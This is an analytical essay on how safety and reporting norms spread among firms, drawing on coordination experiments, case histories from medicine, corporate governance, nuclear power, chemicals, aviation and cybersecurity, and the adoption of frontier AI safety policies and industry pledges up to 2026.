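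Bolander and colleagues call this the curse of shared knowledge. But a single player could not have done much better by reasoning more carefully. Someone who arrived at 8:40 had a colleague who arrived at either 8:30 or 8:50. Players who arrived at 8:30 nearly always went to the canteen, while those who arrived at 8:50 went there half the time. If the two times are equally likely, a player who went to the office at 8:40 would have missed the colleague about seven times out of ten. To avoid the losses, both players had to change their plan together, and the rules did not let them agree on a new one.

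The game contradicts the prediction that people will never act on shared knowledge, but it also shows why acting on it can be risky. Players met in the canteen more than 80% of the time when both arrived before 8:50, but almost half of the pairs ended up in different places when one player arrived at 8:50. Two developers that have exchanged several assurances might likewise coordinate most of the time, and fail mostly when one has only just learned that the other is willing.

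### A soap opera heard alone or together

A public broadcast can change behaviour by persuading listeners and by letting them know that their neighbours have heard the same thing. A 2013 field experiment separated these effects in San Bartolomé Quialana, a town of about 2,500 people in Oaxaca, Mexico. The researcher worked with UNESCO on a 57-minute audio soap opera about a loving husband who gradually becomes violent.

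The town had a loudspeaker on the roof of the town hall, but hills kept the sound from reaching some houses. In the area without reception, field workers gave randomly chosen households the soap opera on a CD. They described it as an exclusive preview and hid any sign that other households were getting it too. The soap opera could persuade these listeners, but they had no reason to think their neighbours had heard it. In the area within the loudspeaker's range, field workers invited randomly chosen households to listen together in a cafeteria. The other households there could hear the broadcast from home.

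Over the next few days, the researcher surveyed 340 people in 200 households. People invited to the cafeteria differed from those given a CD in several ways:

- They were 20 percentage points more likely to sign a petition for a support group for victims.
- They were also 20 points more likely to say that they would step in or call the police if they heard a neighbour beating his wife.
- They believed more strongly that the community saw violence against women as a serious problem, by about 0.65 standard deviations.

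The CD had no detectable effect compared with hearing nothing. The loudspeaker also changed people's beliefs without any meeting, though the evidence that it changed what they would do was weaker.

Public exposure also made people more pessimistic about whether violence would decline. They may have realised how common it was, or expected a backlash from some of the men. Publicity can similarly backfire for a reporting norm. If an industry body announces that hardly any company reports its failures, a company that was considering reporting its own may decide not to be the exception.

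This is some of the best evidence that publicity matters for a real norm, but it comes from a single town. Households received CDs or invitations at random, but whether they could hear the loudspeaker depended on the hills. The researcher found that households in the two areas were similar in many respects, but they may have differed in others. Only about a quarter of the invited households went to the cafeteria. People could also discuss the story afterwards, so conversation with neighbours may explain some of the effect, along with knowing what those neighbours had heard.

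*Silence Begets Violence* (Green and colleagues, 2018) tested videos that encouraged villagers in Uganda to speak out about violence against women. It argues that people often keep quiet because others punish accusers. After the video campaign, villagers became less inclined to punish people who reported violence, and there was much less violence against women. But the experiment did not compare public with private viewing, so it can't show whether common knowledge caused the change.

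### What carries over to companies

AI developers can coordinate more easily than these participants because there are few of them and they deal with each other year after year. Devetag and colleagues describe experiments in which groups of nine or more always ended up choosing low numbers, while pairs did well if they stayed together but not if they kept changing partners. In another study they describe, groups of five that stayed together generally coordinated without advice. When players changed groups every round, even advice read aloud did not help, though a larger bonus did. In *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, Alshaikhmubarak, Hales and colleagues report that Feltovich and Oda also found that players often coordinate faster and earn more with a fixed partner.

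Companies can also talk before they act. In their study of assurance games, Blume and colleagues note that players regularly reach the best outcome if each has to send a free message first. When messages were optional and cost a little, players sent far fewer but could still coordinate about as often, perhaps because people can learn something from a partner's decision not to pay for a message. Unlike these players, developers can ask questions, meet in person and sign agreements.

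Lawyers may make coordination harder. The theory's most pessimistic predictions depend on players reasoning through every step in a chain of doubts. Students and online workers usually stop after a step or two, but a general counsel's job includes asking what happens if the rival backs out. A company might therefore need more reassurance than a student does, at least before publishing something that could lead to a lawsuit.

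A company also has to convince several people, whereas each player in the experiments decided alone. The head of safety may be sure that a rival will report because she has known her counterpart there for ten years, but the board has only her word for it. An open commitment gives everyone involved in the decision the same evidence.

Fixed groups probably coordinate well partly because members see after each round whether somebody has let them down. Developers often can't see this, so they may benefit less from their long relationships than laboratory players do.

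The experiments suggest that a few private conversations would often be enough for low-risk reports, such as those about a shared testing tool. The experiments are much weaker evidence about reports that could cost a company millions, because the participants had little to lose. Common knowledge becomes more important when people reason more carefully or could lose more.

### How to test this on firms

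An experiment on firms would have to keep the message the same and change only what each firm knows about the others. For example, an industry body could ask firms whether they would report their safety failures if three rivals did too. If enough of them agreed, it would tell them so in one of three ways:

1. Each firm gets a private letter saying that enough rivals are willing.
2. Each firm gets the same letter with a list of everyone who received it.
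3. The firms hear the same words together at a closed meeting.

If the third method worked better than the second, the reason could be common knowledge or personal contact. A video call where only the host can speak would help separate the two. A press conference would be a poor substitute for the closed meeting because it also puts each firm's reputation at stake.

The researchers would need to measure the reports firms actually made, since a firm can easily promise to report and then not do it. They should also ask each firm beforehand how many rivals it expected to report, and how many rivals it thought expected it to report. Without those answers, they couldn't tell whether a successful meeting had changed firms' expectations of each other or simply persuaded them that reporting was a good idea.

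The hardest problem is finding enough industries. Firms in the same industry affect each other, so six AI developers count as one observation. Suppose reporting takes hold in 80% of industries after a meeting and 50% after private letters. Researchers would need about 39 industries in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. They might find that many among regional groups of hospitals or small software suppliers, but not among frontier AI developers.

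Researchers could instead try to learn more from existing networks. Liddell and DeDeo found two features associated with success at tasks that require common knowledge: ties among a person's contacts, and betweenness centrality, which measures how often the person lies on the shortest path between two others. But if six developers all watch one another, they all have the same position in the network, so neither feature can explain why one reports and another doesn't.

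The experiment should also vary how much a firm loses by reporting alone. If common knowledge matters mainly when that loss is large, private letters should work nearly as well as a meeting when the firm would lose little, and much worse when it would lose a lot. If the meeting has the same advantage in both cases, the size of the loss does not determine how a norm spreads.

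## How practices spread in other industries

Older industries have records of hundreds of firms adopting a practice with real money and reputations at stake, which neither the laboratory nor the AI industry can offer. But nobody assigned these firms their partners at random, as Centola did with the members of his online health community, so it is hard to tell whether one firm influenced another or both had the same reason to act.

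### How to read an adoption record

An adoption record lists which firms took up a practice and when. If firms adopted it jointly, the record should show few adoptions for a long time and then a jump at a public event. Testing for contagion also requires data on which firms dealt with each other, because if a practice spreads by contagion, firms with more partners that have already adopted it should be more likely to adopt it themselves.

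An S-shaped adoption curve can arise even when firms ignore each other, so it doesn't show whether they influenced one another. *Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001) gives the example of a product whose price falls steadily. If the amounts that buyers will pay follow a bell curve, a few buy early, most buy as the price passes the middle of the range, and a few buy late.

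Partners' adoption dates can be linked even when no firm influences another. Suppose each firm has five partners, chosen at random, and pays no attention to them. For six months, every firm that hasn't yet adopted the practice has a 2% chance per month of doing so. Then a regulator starts asking questions, and the chance rises to 10% for the next six months. A researcher who pools the whole year will find that firms with at least one adopting partner adopted at a rate of about 7.8% a month, and firms with none at about 3.5%. This gap looks like strong contagion, but it arises because firms were more likely to have adopting partners late in the year, when the regulator was pressing everybody. Within any one month, the two groups adopted at the same rate.

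The regulator in this example is a common shock, an event that pushes many firms in the same direction. The sociologist Max Weber's illustration was a street full of people who open their umbrellas when it starts to rain. Two other causes can also look like contagion:

| What really happened | Why it looks like contagion | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A common shock hit every firm | By the time firms respond, many have adopting partners | Compare firms within the same month |
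| Similar firms chose each other as partners | Cautious firms deal with cautious firms, and all adopt early | Compare firms that are alike but have different partners |
| A shared supplier persuaded its clients | Clients of the same supplier often know each other | See whether clients with no adopting partners adopt just as early |

Similarity between partners can explain much of what looks like contagion. Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009) studied how a mobile phone service spread among 27 million users of an instant messaging network. They compared people who were alike in other ways and found that similarity between friends explained more than half of the apparent contagion.

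Common shocks can also look like joint adoption, since both produce a sudden jump in the number of firms using a practice. After a common shock, each firm would adopt the practice even if the others didn't. Under joint adoption, some firms should have been willing earlier but waited for the others, and some should stop if the others do. Adoption dates alone can't distinguish the two, so a researcher needs the text of the agreement, or minutes and letters from before the event.

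### The doctors and the new antibiotic

For decades, the standard evidence of contagion among professionals was *Medical Innovation* (1966), a study by the sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel. They traced how 125 doctors in four small Illinois cities took up tetracycline, an antibiotic that the drug company Lederle launched in November 1953. They used prescription records to date each doctor's adoption. Each doctor also named up to three colleagues they discussed medicine with and up to three they went to for advice. Coleman and colleagues concluded that the drug had spread through these ties. Centola and Macy later cited the doctors as an example of people who wait for colleagues to try something first.

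Van den Bulte and Lilien noticed that the analysis left out Lederle's heavy marketing. The company budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States in the first year, or two a week. It also bought 26 advertisements in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and sent salesmen to doctors' offices. The omission is odd because the study had begun as market research for Pfizer, which wanted to know whether to keep advertising in that same journal.

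To measure marketing, Van den Bulte and Lilien counted advertising pages in three medical magazines. They estimated that the effect of an advertisement fades by a quarter each month. If *m*ₜ is the number of new pages in month *t*, the marketing still at work is

*M*ₜ = *m*ₜ + 0.75 *M*ₜ₋₁.

They then estimated each doctor's chance of adopting the drug in a given month from the doctor's age, reading habits and other traits, and from how many of the doctor's contacts had already adopted it. The data covered 121 doctors over 17 months, and 105 of them had prescribed the drug by the end.

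When the model left out marketing, the odds of adopting were two to three times as high for a doctor with the greatest possible exposure to adopters as for one with none. Once the model included marketing, this apparent contagion effect was no longer statistically significant under any of the four measures of exposure. Lederle's advertising predicted adoption, but its competitors' advertising did not.

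The marketing figure was the same for every doctor in a given month, so the reanalysis works much like the same-month comparison in the regulator example. Among doctors deciding at the same time, those with more adopting colleagues weren't detectably quicker to adopt. The reanalysis could have missed an effect, because Lederle's marketing and the doctors' exposure to adopters rose together, with correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8, and 121 doctors is a small sample for separating the two. One of the four estimates still put the odds of adoption about 1.7 times as high for a fully exposed doctor as for an unexposed one, though that could easily be chance.

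The doctors' own accounts also suggest that colleagues may have had some influence. Of 87 adopters, 52% first heard of tetracycline from a salesman and only 10% from a colleague. But colleagues were the most common final source of information before a doctor adopted the drug, at 28%, compared with 5% for salesmen. Van den Bulte and Lilien concede that their model doesn't separate hearing about a drug from deciding to use it, so it might miss colleagues' influence on the decision.

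The type of drug probably matters too. Tetracycline closely resembled antibiotics that doctors already trusted, and they could see within days whether it worked, so they had little reason to wait for other doctors' opinions. In *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion*, Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Valente (2008) studied doctors in three cities and a drug for a chronic infection, whose results took longer to judge. In a later published version, Iyengar et al. (2011) found contagion even after controlling for marketing. Colleagues who prescribed the drug heavily had more influence than those who had only tried it.

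The AI industry's record has the same problem, because governments, journalists and outside evaluators push all developers toward the same practices at about the same time.

### Poison pills and golden parachutes

Companies can pass practices to each other through their boards. In the 1980s, American companies facing many hostile takeovers adopted two defences. A poison pill lets existing shareholders buy new shares at a discount if a hostile buyer acquires too large a stake, which makes the takeover prohibitively expensive. A golden parachute is a contract that pays executives a large sum if they lose their jobs after a takeover.

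*Corporate Elite Networks and Governance Changes in the 1980s* (Davis and Greve, 1997) compared how poison pills and golden parachutes spread among Fortune 500 companies. Poison pills, which deter hostile takeovers, spread quickly between companies that shared directors. Golden parachutes, which compensate executives who lose their jobs after a takeover, spread slowly among companies in the same metropolitan area.

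Davis and Greve attribute the difference to legitimacy. A director could present a poison pill to another board as a way to protect shareholders from a low takeover offer. A golden parachute looked self-serving, so few directors would want to be known for recommending it. Executives could still find out what their neighbours had been given and ask for the same.

*Who Killed the Inner Circle?* (Chu and Davis, 2016) summarises an earlier study by Davis, which found that sharing a director with one company that had a poison pill raised a company's rate of adoption by about 60%. With three such ties the rate more than doubled, and with six, where the effect peaked, it was about 2.5 times as high. The first tie therefore made the most difference. If every company had needed to see three adopters before adopting a pill itself, the first two ties would have had no effect. The pattern is closer to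 simple contagion, although a mixture of companies with low and high thresholds could also produce it.

Besides contact, a court ruling helped poison pills spread. In November 1985, Delaware's highest court upheld the pill in *Moran v. Household*. Heron and Lie (2015) cite a count by Ryngaert in which the number of pills rose by 850% between the ruling and the end of 1986. The ruling removed each company's fear that a judge would strike its pill down. This was not joint adoption, because a pill protects a company whether or not others have one. The lawyer Martin Lipton had devised the pill, and many of the companies that adopted it also shared advisers from a small number of law firms and banks.

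These rival explanations weaken the case for contagion through boards but don't refute it. Companies adopted both defences in response to the same takeover wave, but the defences spread through different ties, which the wave alone wouldn't explain.

Chu and Davis also simulated the spread of the pill, once on the board ties of 1982 and once on those of 2010. On the 1982 network, two thirds of the companies adopting in the tenth quarter had ties to at least three adopters, but so did half of the companies that hadn't yet adopted. By this count, companies with that many ties were adopting at only about twice the rate of the others.

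On the 2010 network, only 25% of the companies adopting in that quarter had three such ties. After five simulated years, 50% of companies had a poison pill, compared with 62% on the older network. Boards had stopped favouring directors who already held several seats, and the average company's ties to other boards had fallen from about seven to five within a decade. Even a good practice could no longer spread quickly this way if companies adopted it only after several of their partners had.

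American competition law generally bars direct competitors from sharing directors, so practices mostly can't spread between AI developers through shared directors. The point about legitimacy applies more readily. If lawyers regard a kind of report as an admission of guilt, a safety executive may recommend it only to people she knows well.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier, a valve had stuck open in the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake. That core did not melt because the reactor was running at low power. Babcock & Wilcox had designed both reactors. One of the company's engineers wanted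 to warn its other customers, but no warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

The industry responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which every American operator joined. INPO inspects plants, trains staff, analyses incidents and passes on the lessons. Wallace (2011), a former nuclear executive, says in the presentation *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* that industry leaders formed it in less than six months. According to *our history*, by the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), INPO was formally established in December 1979, after a presidential commission had reported on the accident.

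This is as clear a case of joint adoption as the older industries offer. The accident was a common shock, but it can't fully explain the adoption, because a company can't set up an exchange of incident reports on its own. The operators also had unusually strong reasons to want each other to succeed. According to Wallace, the industry had run reactors for a combined 400 years without a major event before the accident. Afterwards it cancelled 100 planned plants and got no new licence for 32 years. Rising costs and weak demand for electricity explain some of those cancellations, but every operator could see that an accident at another company would hurt its own business.

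The Price-Anderson Act also ties nuclear operators together financially, by making all of them help pay for a serious accident at any one plant. Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the government regulator, calls this a suicide pact. The title of Rees's 1994 history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to the same predicament.

Electric utilities at the time were also mostly regional monopolies, so a plant that admitted a fault to its peers didn't lose customers to them. In terms of the five factors that Askell and colleagues listed, the shared downside was very large and the advantage of staying silent was small, which comes close to an assurance game. AI developers share some of the downside but compete for the same customers.

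INPO can't issue fines, but it can shame companies that perform badly. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a yearly conference at which the chief executives meet in closed session and see their companies ranked from best to worst. Because they see the ranking together, each company's position becomes common knowledge among them, which wouldn't happen if each executive learned his ranking from a private letter. Membership is voluntary in name, but Devanney points out that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

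Peer pressure still had limits. INPO repeatedly warned the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania about poor management, with little result. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had more influence after the shutdown. It took its criticism to the company's board, and the top executives left.

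INPO's effect on plant safety is hard to separate from the government's. Rees considered INPO a surprising success, but The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* points out that the accident also brought more regulation and tougher enforcement, so plants were under pressure from both INPO and the government. Progress was also uneven. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the American watchdog group POGO, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that operators had still not made at 62 or more plants. The regulator had decided what to do about some of them as early as 1978.

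Others could copy the financial tie more easily than the rest of the arrangement. Trout recommends that governments get the leading AI developers to insure each other against catastrophes, ideally through a company they own together. Each would then have a reason to inspect the others. Trout doubts that developers will set this up unprompted. Nuclear operators didn't, since Congress had passed the Price-Anderson Act long before the accident.

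### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Chemical companies also acted together on safety after a disaster, but they achieved much less. In December 1984, gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Canada's chemical industry association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes. By the end of the decade, the American association had adopted it and made it a condition of membership.

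*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program kept their commitments. It used the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government to compare members' plants with nonmembers' plants of similar size in the same line of business from 1987 to 1996. Members improved no faster than nonmembers, and some evidence suggested that they improved more slowly. Companies with dirtier plants had also been more likely to join.

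The programme had almost none of INPO's means of enforcement. Companies largely assessed themselves, and the association had no serious penalty for those that fell short, so a company could benefit from the programme's reputation without paying to clean up. Signing made it common knowledge that all the members had promised, but not that any would keep the promise. A company that doubted its rivals could not find out from the association whether it was the only one spending money.

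The evidence is more favourable for accidents than for pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, found that the programme substantially reduced accidents at members' plants. A plausible reason is that an explosion harms the company's own plant and workers, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. Companies may have followed the codes that paid for themselves and neglected the rest. If so, the joint pledge mainly helped with practices that would have greatly benefited a company even if no others adopted them.

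### Why pilots report their mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain ridge, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots had received no warning.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a system for reporting near misses in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could ground them, so NASA took over the reports the following year. NASA removes names before it passes anything on. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can normally avoid an FAA penalty, though accidents and crimes aren't covered.

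Pilots, controllers and others have since sent in more than two million reports, recently around 100,000 a year. Nobody had to coordinate them, because the protection goes only to the person who files and is worth having even if no other pilot reports anything. A pilot's threshold is therefore zero. Pilots may well have heard about the system from colleagues, but they didn't need any assurance about what those colleagues would do.

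The number of reports is weaker evidence about safety, because it doesn't show what share of their mistakes pilots report. Flying also became safer over the same decades for many other reasons, including better aircraft. And the people reporting are individuals who risk their licences, whereas an airline risks losing customers and weakening its defence in court.

Airlines moved later and more gradually. In 2007 the FAA began pooling safety data from airlines, with MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holding the records so that neither the regulator nor competitors could trace them to a company. A few airlines joined at first, and the pool grew to cover most American airline flights. Later members could see that earlier ones had come to no harm, which fits spread by contact. But the FAA was also urging all airlines to join, so, as with tetracycline, contact may not explain the spread.

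### Cyber centres with many readers and few contributors

The models of Gordon and colleagues and of Gal-Or and Ghose gave different predictions about whether firms would contribute to centres for sharing information about cyberattacks. Later experience with a federal exchange fits the more pessimistic prediction better.

A 2015 law protected companies from lawsuits and competition cases over the threat information they shared. The Department of Homeland Security then opened an automated exchange, in which members' computers constantly receive warnings, such as the internet addresses attackers are using, and can send their own. In June 2018 the news site Nextgov reported that about 190 organisations outside the federal government had signed up to receive the warnings, but only six were contributing any.

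This problem persisted. In 2024 the department's inspector general reported that the number of warnings shared through the exchange had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because one federal agency had stopped sending its data. When an exchange has so few contributors, the loss of one can make it collapse.

These figures leave out what security staff share by telephone or through industry-specific centres, which may be much more. They still allow a useful comparison with the pilots. Both groups got legal protection, but a pilot gets it only by reporting. For companies, the 2015 law removed some of the risk of contributing but added no reason to contribute, and silent members received the same warnings as everybody else. In the threshold model, the law lowered the cost of contributing, but for most members that cost still exceeded the stand-alone benefit.

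A researcher who looked only at the membership list would have concluded that sharing had spread to 190 organisations. Excluding the members that shared nothing might have given them a reason to contribute, but it would also have put the contributors at risk, because attackers can use a company that misses a warning to reach its customers and suppliers.

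## Safety policies and joint pledges among AI developers since 2023

AI developers have made most of their safety promises in public and on known dates, which leaves an adoption record much like that of the poison pill. Some have also written down what they would do if rivals were less careful, which firms in older industries rarely did.

### Twelve policies in eighteen months

In a frontier safety policy, a developer sets out how it will test its models for severe dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, and which safeguards it will add if it finds them. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published such a policy by December 2025. METR checked each policy for nine elements, and counting them company by company gives the last column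 of this table:

| Developer | First published | Elements out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 9 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 9 |
| Naver (South Korea) | June 2024 | 5 |
| Magic | July 2024 | 7 |
| Meta | February 2025 | 9 |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | February 2025 | 9 |
| Cohere (Canada) | February 2025 | 4 |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | 9 |
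| Amazon | February 2025 | 8 |
| xAI | February 2025, as a draft | 6 |
| Nvidia | By March 2025 | 5 |

OpenAI published a safety policy within three months of Anthropic, and Google DeepMind followed five months later. This sequence could reflect copying, but either of two outside influences could also have led all three companies to act without influencing one another. METR was promoting such policies to developers, much as Lederle promoted tetracycline to doctors, and the British government had asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

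On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish a safety policy before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more signed later. Over the next eight months, only Naver and Magic published new policies. Then Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs between 3 and 10 February 2025. Six companies are unlikely to have copied one another within eight days after months of publishing nothing new, so the shared deadline must explain most of the increase.

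Companies might have waited for the deadline because none wanted to publish alone, or just because people finish work when it is due. Later events favour the second explanation. By METR's count, eight of the twenty signers, including the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, still had no policy ten months after the deadline, yet the other twelve did not withdraw theirs. Companies apparently did not need everyone else to publish a policy before they would, and probably needed few, if any, others to do so. The Seoul pledge encouraged them to publish by setting a deadline that was embarrassing to miss.

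Part of this norm is now a legal requirement. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. Anthropic (2026) now keeps one document to comply with SB 53 and similar rules and uses its original policy for voluntary measures beyond them, so only the original policy can still provide much evidence about norms.

### What the later policies copied

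Later developers copied the format more reliably than the demanding parts. All twelve policies include safeguards for releasing a model, some form of oversight, and a plan for updating the policy. Only eight include conditions for halting a model's development, and only seven include a commitment to test models hard enough to bring out everything they can do. Weaker tests may underestimate the danger.

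The three earliest policies contain all nine elements, and the nine later ones contain 6.9 on average. Cohere's policy has the same general form as the others but covers quite different dangers, such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination. Unlike most other developers, xAI and Magic rely heavily on scores on standard tests.

Some evidence suggests that the content of safety policies spread through ties between companies. The policies of the six Frontier Model Forum members contain 8.8 of the nine elements on average, compared with 6.0 for the six companies outside it. The only outsider with all nine is G42, in which Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024. However, the Forum's members also build most of the strongest models, so they had more reason to write thorough policies. The policies' vocabulary also suggests some borrowing. OpenAI's first framework graded dangers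 as low, medium, high or critical, and Microsoft later used the same four grades.

METR's table has two weaknesses as evidence of copying. It describes the policy versions in force in December 2025, and companies had revised several of these since first publishing them. It also records whether an element is present but not how strict it is, so a firm promise to stop counts the same as a vague intention to consider stopping.

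### Safeguards that depend on rivals

In the threshold model, a developer can see what its rivals do but not how many developers would have to act before each rival joined in. Three developers have partly revealed their own thresholds in policies that take rivals' actions into account.

Google DeepMind explained in the February 2025 version of its framework that some safeguards do society much less good unless every developer of equally capable models uses them, and that its own adoption "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". For example, if six companies each have a dangerous model that thieves want, strong security at five of them achieves little while the sixth has weak security. Google DeepMind's threshold for adopting a safeguard like this could be as high as all five rivals.

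OpenAI's April 2025 framework commits it to certain safeguards without waiting for rivals to adopt them. But if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to stay more protective than the rival.

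These conditions limit how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, but they would work less well if every developer had them, because the least careful developer would end up setting the standard for all of them. Suppose three companies keep their safeguards at level 8 on a scale of 10, and a fourth releases an equally capable model with safeguards at level 3. Each of the three could drop to level 4 and still be more protective than the fourth. Each could also argue that dropping added little risk, since a less protected model was already available, and the argument would get easier to make with every company that used it.

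Anthropic had a similar clause earlier. The 2023 version of its policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic added that it might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones. If it did so, it would acknowledge how large the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

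The exception appeared at Anthropic in October 2024, at Google DeepMind in February 2025 and at OpenAI in April 2025, with no joint event to prompt it. A practice spreading by contact would follow this pattern, but so might three companies responding independently to increased competition, and three dates are not enough to tell which happened.

These clauses are the most direct evidence AI developers have provided of thresholds, but they are imprecise. The word "may" means that they don't commit a company to anything, and a rival can't easily tell which safeguards the company would consider comparable. A company might also write such a clause to excuse a decision it would make anyway.

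### Anthropic stops promising to pause alone

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic made the industry's best-known unilateral promise. The company would not train a more capable model unless it could show in advance that its safety measures were adequate, even if that meant stopping while others continued. It dropped this promise in February 2026.

Perrigo (2026) reported the decision in the *Time* article *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told him that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. It will delay development if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

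Anthropic mainly argued that if it paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. In 2023 it had hoped that rivals would make similar promises and that governments would turn them into law, but governments had moved slowly. Its tests also often failed to show clearly whether a model had become dangerous, and it doubted that one company could meet the strictest security requirements without outside help.

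In place of the old promise, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also committed to publishing reports on the risks of its models. Anthropic says that these appear every three to six months and that independent outsiders review them.

Chris Painter of METR told Perrigo that he approved of the emphasis on openness. But he took the change as a sign that Anthropic had moved to triage because methods for assessing and controlling risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without fixed thresholds that require a company to stop, danger could rise gradually without setting off an alarm.

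The threshold model also suggests that when one company stops being willing to go first, the outcome can change for the whole industry. In the chain of six developers with thresholds from 0 to 5, the developer with a threshold of 0 goes first and the others follow. If its threshold rises to 1, nobody starts, although the other five are as willing as before.

Anthropic could reply that no such chain existed. METR had found conditions for halting development in seven other policies, but a company can write such a condition without being ready to stop while competitors continue. Anthropic never paused for long on its own under the old policy, so nobody had tested whether rivals would also stop.

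The decision fits an assurance game with a high critical belief. Anthropic still says it would accept strong safeguards across the industry, but it no longer thinks that pausing alone is worth the risk. The decision also fits a prisoner's dilemma in which a company that wants to keep racing blames its rivals. The new condition slightly favors the first reading, because a company that only wanted an excuse would have had little reason to promise a delay when it was in the lead and had the most to gain from racing. But Anthropic's own leaders decide whether it is leading, so the promise is hard to enforce.

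### What the signers of 2023 did afterwards

Most of the promises discussed so far were written by individual companies, but developers have also signed pledges together, beginning at the White House in July 2023. The Verge's *Meta, Google, and OpenAI promise the White House they’ll develop AI responsibly* lists the first seven signers as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. Apple became the sixteenth signer in July 2024.

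The companies made eight commitments, which included testing their models for dangers, sharing information about risks with one another and with governments, protecting their models from theft, and helping people recognise AI-generated content.

Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether the companies had kept these promises. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators and looked for public evidence that each company had met them. A company's score is the share of indicators it met.

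The sixteen companies averaged about 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The first seven signers averaged about 69% and the eight that joined in September about 45%, while Apple scored 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero.

The gap between early and late signers fits a pattern in which companies with low thresholds sign first and mean it, while later ones sign because staying out has become awkward. Similarly, companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join Responsible Care. But later signers such as Palantir and Salesforce mainly build products for other companies and do not train the most capable models, so they had less to test and report. The White House had also invited the leading developers first, so the order of signing is weak evidence of who was keen.

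The scores measure what companies disclosed, so the very low scores for security may partly reflect companies that protect their models well without describing how. But undisclosed compliance does little more to support a norm than noncompliance does, because a rival deciding whether to keep its own promise can respond only to what it sees. Most companies disclosed nothing about their security.

Wang and colleagues had no scores from before July 2023, so even the 83% score does not show that the pledge changed anything. OpenAI and Anthropic were already testing their models for dangers when they signed. To estimate the effect of signing, researchers would need to compare each company before and after the pledge, or compare signers with similar companies that were never asked to sign.

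### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence over lunch with President Trump. The six were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls that they promised to set up:

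1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves during training and use, including whether it breaks into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

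The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding".

The pledge was prepared in a way that fits the theory of common knowledge. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, thought of the idea after talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that he circulated a draft before the lunch and that Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped gather support. These private conversations could establish who was willing. The signing then let every signer see that the others had committed, and Trump published the signatures the same day.

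xAI, which does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, also signed the Accord at the event. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended, but neither company signed. Both companies had already published safety policies with most of METR's nine elements, so their decision not to sign does not show that they reject the practices in the Accord.

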